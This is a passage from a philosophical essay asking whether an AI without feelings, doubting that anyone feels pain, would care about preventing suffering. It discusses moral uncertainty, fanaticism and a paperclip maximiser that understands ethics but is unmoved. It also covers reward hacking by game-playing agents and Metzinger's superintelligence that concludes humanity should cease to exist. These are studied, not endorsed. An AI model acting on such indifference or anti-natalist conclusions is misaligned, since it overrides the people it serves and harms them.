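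Balog would answer that value based only on desires and dispositions isn't value as people understand it. If she is right, Frankish is using the word "bad" to mean something else. When Hippocrates attributed epilepsy to the brain instead of the gods, he was still describing the same illness, because the idea of a seizure never depended on the gods. It is much less clear that the idea of badness is independent of feeling.

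As a prediction about people, though, Frankish's view is more believable. He points out that believing in illusionism doesn't make pain less distressing, so human illusionists are often reminded why they cared about it. The doctors who accepted Hippocrates's account also had a prior wish to help their patients. A reasoner that has never felt anything would have no earlier concern for pain to preserve when it learned the corrected description.

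### When would denial lead to indifference?

If the reasoner goes beyond its evidence and denies that anyone feels pain, its conclusion about the burned hand depends on what it thinks can make something bad.

| What can make something bad | What the reasoner concludes about the burn |
|---|---|
| Only felt states | Nothing bad has happened |
| Felt states, and also frustrated desires | It is bad, but less bad than people think |
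| Frustrated desires, dislike or similar reactions, and not feeling | It is as bad as people think |

Only the combination of strong illusionism with Exclusive Phenomenal Value leads to indifference. But a reasoner that called agony a real brain state could reach nearly the same result if it thought that only the awfulness people say is directly revealed to them could make agony bad, and that introspection had made up this awfulness. Kammerer warns that milder illusionists, who accept that experience exists but think people are wrong about its nature, can't rule this out. If introspection is systematically mistaken about pain, as they admit, it may also be mistaken about whether pain is bad.

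Step 5 is therefore too strong if it means that denying felt pain rules out every other reason to think pain is bad. It is right, however, that the reasoner lacks the evidence that convinces most people. The reasoner could find that a burn frustrates a powerful desire, but it has no clear way to discover that frustrated desires are bad. This problem isn't specific to pain, since the reasoner would face it with most other things it might consider bad.

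People choose among the theories in the table partly by their intuitions about cases like Piotr's. A reasoner without such intuitions would probably have to take its theory of value from its designers or from what people have written. Much of that writing would lead it to the first row. Many philosophers think a creature matters because it can have experiences, and Kammerer notes that the European Union's Lisbon Treaty makes a similar assumption about animals. If a machine learned from people that suffering matters only because of how it feels, and then decided that nobody feels anything, it would have no reason left to care about suffering.

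## Would remaining doubt give the system a reason to prevent suffering?

The reasoner's evidence doesn't justify certainty that nobody has ever been in agony. It could still conclude that probably nobody has, but people often act to prevent harms they think are unlikely. Someone who thinks there is a one in ten chance that a gas pipe is leaking will usually call an engineer.

### A one in ten chance

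Suppose the reasoner is much more sceptical than the observer in the earlier example with four hypotheses. It assigns a probability of 0.2 to phenomenal suffering existing, and 0.5 to suffering being intrinsically bad if it exists. It can prevent one burned hand by giving up 1 unit of whatever it values. A burn that is both felt and intrinsically bad would be 100 units bad.

The probability that the burn would be bad is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so the expected benefit of preventing it is 0.1 × 100 = 10 units, ten times the 1 unit given up to prevent it. Prevention stops being worthwhile only when the product of the two probabilities falls below 0.01, as it would if they were 0.02 and 0.4.

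In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend this kind of reasoning for moral as well as factual doubts. They imagine Alice, who could spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that protect children from malaria. She knows exactly what the nets would do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. They think she should consider how strong her reasons would be on each moral view, and weight each view by how probable she finds it. The reasoner has both kinds of doubt, since the 0.2 is about what exists and the 0.5 is about what is bad.

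A more cautious reasoner might prevent the burn even when the expected cost of doing so exceeds the expected benefit. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, note that accepting a loss of 1 unit to avoid a 1% chance of losing 1,000 is ordinary arithmetic. Precaution in a stricter sense would mean, for example, accepting a loss of 10 units to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500, when the expected loss is only 5. But they add that caution can support either side of a decision, since banning some kinds of fishing is cautious about pain in fish and allowing them is cautious about people's livelihoods and freedom.

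### Where would the numbers come from?

A reasoner with no evidence about whether felt agony is bad can't find a neutral starting probability by treating all the possibilities as equally likely, because the result depends on how it lists them. The probability that agony is bad is 0.5 if the options are "bad" and "not bad", but a third if they are "bad", "good" and "neutral". Kammerer, who argues that experience probably has no special moral significance if physicalism is true, might choose a number below 0.5, and Dung, who disagrees, might choose a higher one.

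The reasoner may be unable to rule out Pautz's inverted laws, on which people who scream are in bliss, even though it seems absurd to humans that agony could be good. The table keeps the 0.2, the 100 and the loss of 1, but now the feeling behind the scream might be good by as much as it might be bad.

| If the burn is felt, probability that the feeling is bad | Probability that it is good | Expected benefit of prevention | Worth 1 unit? |
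|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | No |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 2 | Yes |

Prevention is worthwhile only if "bad" is more probable than "good" by more than 0.05, which is a small gap. People flee from burns, so a reasoner that took seriously the possibility that feelings help move the body would probably favour "bad" by more than that.

The 100 is harder to defend. Suppose the reasoner's 1 unit is a tonne of steel that it wanted for paperclips. It could find out how many pleasant evenings a person would give up to avoid a burn, but it couldn't work out from such data how many tonnes of steel a burn is worth, because the burn is compared only with other things people care about.

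MacAskill and colleagues think such comparisons can be true or false, but that the right one is hard to find. For any moral theory, there is another that ranks every option the same way but makes everything matter ten or a thousand times as much. They rely on theoretical arguments and intuitions about cases to choose between these versions. The reasoner can follow the arguments, but it has no intuition about how bad agony is.

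For theories that can't be compared on one scale, they recommend rescaling each theory's scores so that all are equally spread out and no theory dominates just because its numbers are bigger. When there are only two options, such as preventing the burn or not, the more probable theory then determines the choice. In the example, "felt suffering is bad" and "felt suffering isn't bad" both have a probability of 0.5, so the result is a tie, and it would remain a tie even if the burn were a million units bad. The strong case for prevention in the original sum therefore depends on a comparison that the reasoner may be unable to make.

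### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

If the reasoner does accept such comparisons, it may have the opposite problem. A one in a billion chance of a harm of a trillion units is an expected harm of 1,000 units. However sceptical the reasoner became, a large enough possible harm could still determine its decisions.

Philosophers call this *fanaticism*. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, defines it as the view that one should pay any finite price for a tiny probability of gaining enough, or of avoiding a large enough loss. Most people find that hard to accept, but the alternatives have costs too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, prove that every theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features:

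- It recommends giving up a sure thing, however good, for an arbitrarily tiny chance of an enormous gain.
- It permits passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts the first. Another response is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) gives one in a trillion as an example.

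The reasoner can't avoid the problem by setting the probability of felt suffering to zero. MacAskill and colleagues note, about moral theories, that a probability of zero is usually understood to mean that no future evidence could change one's mind. They also show that an act's expected value is undefined if one theory makes the act infinitely wrong, another makes it infinitely right, and both have some probability. They reply that the same problem arises with ordinary factual doubts, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution in either case.

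None of this justifies ignoring the burned hand, because the probability in the example is one in ten, and no sensible cutoff would exclude that. Fanaticism becomes a serious worry only if the reasoner is nearly certain that nobody feels anything, or that feelings don't matter.

Large numbers can have a similar effect without tiny probabilities. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong estimate that there are about 10<sup>19</sup> insects. If each could feel a millionth as much pleasure and pain as a human, and moral concern should be proportional to that capacity, insects together would matter more than a thousand times as much as all living humans. A reasoner that took possible suffering seriously might decide that human burns were a minor concern.

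### Is there anything to lose?

A shorter argument avoids estimating the 0.5 or the 100. The reasoner does some good by preventing burns if suffering is bad, and loses nothing that matters if nothing is bad. So it might as well act as if suffering were bad.

Carlsmith argues against this kind of reasoning with an imaginary offer from Martha, an angel who knows the truth about ethics. If there are objective values over and above the natural world, she will give you 100 dollars. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred innocent children alive. Someone who thinks that nothing matters without such values should take the deal, since the burning would happen only in a world where it doesn't matter. Carlsmith wouldn't take it, because even if nothing matters, people can still care about not being burned, and nihilism gives them no reason to stop.

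The same goes for the paperclip maker. Its goal is to make paperclips whether or not anything is objectively good, so a tonne of steel used to protect hands is a loss to it.

O'Neill (2023), in *A Normativity Wager for Skeptics*, considers someone closer to an agnostic reasoner, a sceptic who suspends judgment about whether there are any reasons to do anything. O'Neill thinks the usual wagers wouldn't directly end the sceptic's doubts, but a suitably framed choice would motivate her to try to act on whatever reasons she might have. That may be true of a human sceptic, but an AI would respond in the same way only if it cared about doing what it has reason to do, and its designers may not have given it that concern.

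### Convinced but unmoved

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Dung argues that even a system that understood ethics perfectly might not care about it. He is answering philosophers who, like Adelstein, expect a superintelligence to be better than humans at moral reasoning too. One of them, Peter Railton, suggests that a system couldn't easily become superintelligent without learning to respond to the moral features of a situation, because learning to respond to those features and learning to respond to other features depend on each other.

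Dung accepts that a superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world. But if its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will judge any proposal to change that goal by how many paperclips would result. Changing the goal would normally result in fewer, so the system could reconsider its goal but would have no motive to give it up.

Humans sometimes change their deepest goals after reflection. Dung replies that a system's final goal may be more like the drives for food and oxygen, which nobody gives up through reasoning, than like a person's ambitions. Alternatively, humans and AI systems may differ in this respect.

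Olle Häggström has set out a stronger argument for moral machines. It assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that *moral internalism* is true, meaning that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. If so, a superintelligence would be motivated to do what is right. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

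Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. Internalists usually accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent advice but feel no inclination to follow it. They say only that the professor isn't sincerely judging that anything is wrong, or doesn't fully grasp the word. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they could say the same of a superintelligence that announces "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips.

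This seems right, and it applies to the reasoner, which could work out that preventing the burn has an expected benefit of 10 units and then do nothing. An internalist might conclude that the reasoner never really believed the burn was bad, but the hand would still be burned. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate people only if those people meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal. A mind that has never felt anything may not meet that condition.

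Dung also offers some evidence from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns to maximise a reward that its designers specify. Systems trained to play video games have sometimes learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. They were very good at getting the reward even though it was pointless. He admits that this doesn't settle the matter, because it may be that only some rewards can produce a system able to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks, and it is unclear how far the argument applies to systems trained in other ways.

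### Could it act for a moral reason at all?

Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* that a system without feelings can be a moral agent, meaning that it can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. Semler examines four capacities that moral agency requires and finds that none of them depends on experience.

Standard theories explain intentional action by beliefs, desires and intentions. Many beliefs involve no feeling, and desires needn't involve any either. For example, a teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without craving it.

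A moral agent also needs moral concepts and other concepts used in moral reasoning, such as pain. Semler accepts that a being without experience would lack the part of the concept of pain that comes from feeling pain. But people also have a third-person concept of pain, which they use when someone else is hurt. A being with only that concept could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.

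The agent must then respond to moral reasons. Semler imagines a man choosing between a quick way home that would injure a bystander and a slower one that would injure nobody. The man has to notice that the injury is morally relevant, count it against the quick route, and be able to change his decision if the facts change. Feelings help humans do this but can also mislead them, for example through fear or self-interest.

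The last capacity is moral understanding, which Semler describes mainly as the ability to explain why an act is wrong and apply that explanation to new cases. People can understand why hurting an octopus is wrong even though they can't imagine what its suffering is like.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz would reply that people who understand this about octopuses have felt at least some pain of their own, and that a little experience may be enough but some is necessary. Balog takes a similar view of Zombie-Mary. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, since nothing in existence has moral understanding without consciousness, but asks critics to explain what that small amount of experience adds.

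The weak point for the reasoner is the concept of pain. Semler says an agent without experience could know "that causing pain is bad." Such an agent could learn this from people and use it very competently. But the reasoner is asking whether people are right, and it could have all four capacities and still not know whether 0.5 was too high.

Semler also agrees with Dung that an agent without feelings could want others to be well off, and might even have more desires about others than about itself, because it gets no pleasure from satisfying its own. But something other than feeling would have to give it those desires.

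### Preventing pain without a view about experience

Designers could avoid this calculation by building a system whose final goal is to respect what people want. The person at the stove wants the burn to stop. That wish is a functional state, so the system can detect it and act on it without deciding whether anyone feels anything. It would treat an illusionist with a burned hand the same way as anyone else.

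Such a system could still go wrong if it paid attention only to complaints. For example, it might have to choose between two drugs for surgery, one that stops the patient's pain and one that leaves the pain but paralyses the patient and erases the memory afterwards. Patients given either drug would not complain during the operation or later. But people who understood both drugs beforehand would strongly prefer the first, so the system would have to respect informed wishes, including wishes about things the patient will never be able to report.

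Some patients can't express any wishes. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong discuss Kate Bainbridge, whose doctors kept a tube in her airway for months without sedating her because they wrongly assumed that she wasn't conscious. They argue that ordinary expected-value reasoning would have justified sedation, since even a small chance of such great suffering outweighed the downsides of sedation. A system that respects preferences could reach the same decision by considering what people would want in that condition. But it would protect animals only as far as people cared about them, unless its designers made it count animals' wishes too.

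Designers would also have to decide which human preferences count. Gloor's *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* distinguishes the preferences people reveal through their behaviour from those they would have if they were better informed and more consistent. An AI that only inferred preferences from behaviour would never conclude that people were biased, but one that tried to work out their improved preferences might, and it could tell them something they didn't want to hear.

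### A benevolent machine that wants no more people

Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagines a superintelligence that knows more than all of humanity and reasons better about ethics. It has no hostile goals and fully respects the values people gave it. By studying human behaviour and how the mind works, it discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they realise, and that their lives almost never contain as much good as bad. It also finds that suffering has an urgency that happiness lacks, which is why people think helping someone in pain matters more than making a contented person happier.

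In Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence concludes that it should minimise suffering, and that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. People can't see this because of *existence bias*, Metzinger's term for an evolved tendency to do almost anything to go on living. *Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad. Anti-natalists generally want people to stop having children, but don't want to kill anyone already alive. Metzinger still expects that humans would declare war on the machine.

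He isn't predicting this outcome. He also doesn't assume that there are objective moral facts, since the machine works only from human values and what it has learned about human minds. He allows that the central factual premise, that lives contain much more suffering than people notice, may be false, or that people could make it false. Meditation, drugs or changes to the brain might give human lives a positive balance, perhaps with the machine's help, although wild animals would go on suffering.

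So a system could take suffering more seriously than any human does and reach a conclusion that most humans reject. Pearce similarly suggests that a machine told to minimise suffering and maximise happiness might convert everything, including people, into matter arranged for maximum bliss.

Gloor objects that Metzinger's machine doesn't simply discover what humans value, because there is no single correct way to teach an AI ethics. Its conclusion would depend on how its makers told it to treat conflicts between what people want and what their other values imply. For example, its makers could decide in advance that the wish to go on living is never a bias. Gloor also thinks that looking only at suffering and happiness leaves out people's life goals and what gives their lives meaning.

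Metzinger's machine assumes that people have experiences. Doubt about that wouldn't necessarily change the reasoner's verdict. Suppose a typical life contains 60 units of suffering and 40 of happiness, for a balance of −20. If the reasoner gives each a 0.1 probability of being real and mattering, the expected balance shrinks to −2 but stays negative. Doubt would change the answer only if the reasoner also valued something that doesn't depend on feeling. If people's wish to go on living counted for 5 units whether or not anyone feels anything, a machine that was sure about suffering would still put the balance at −15, while the reasoner would put it at +3.
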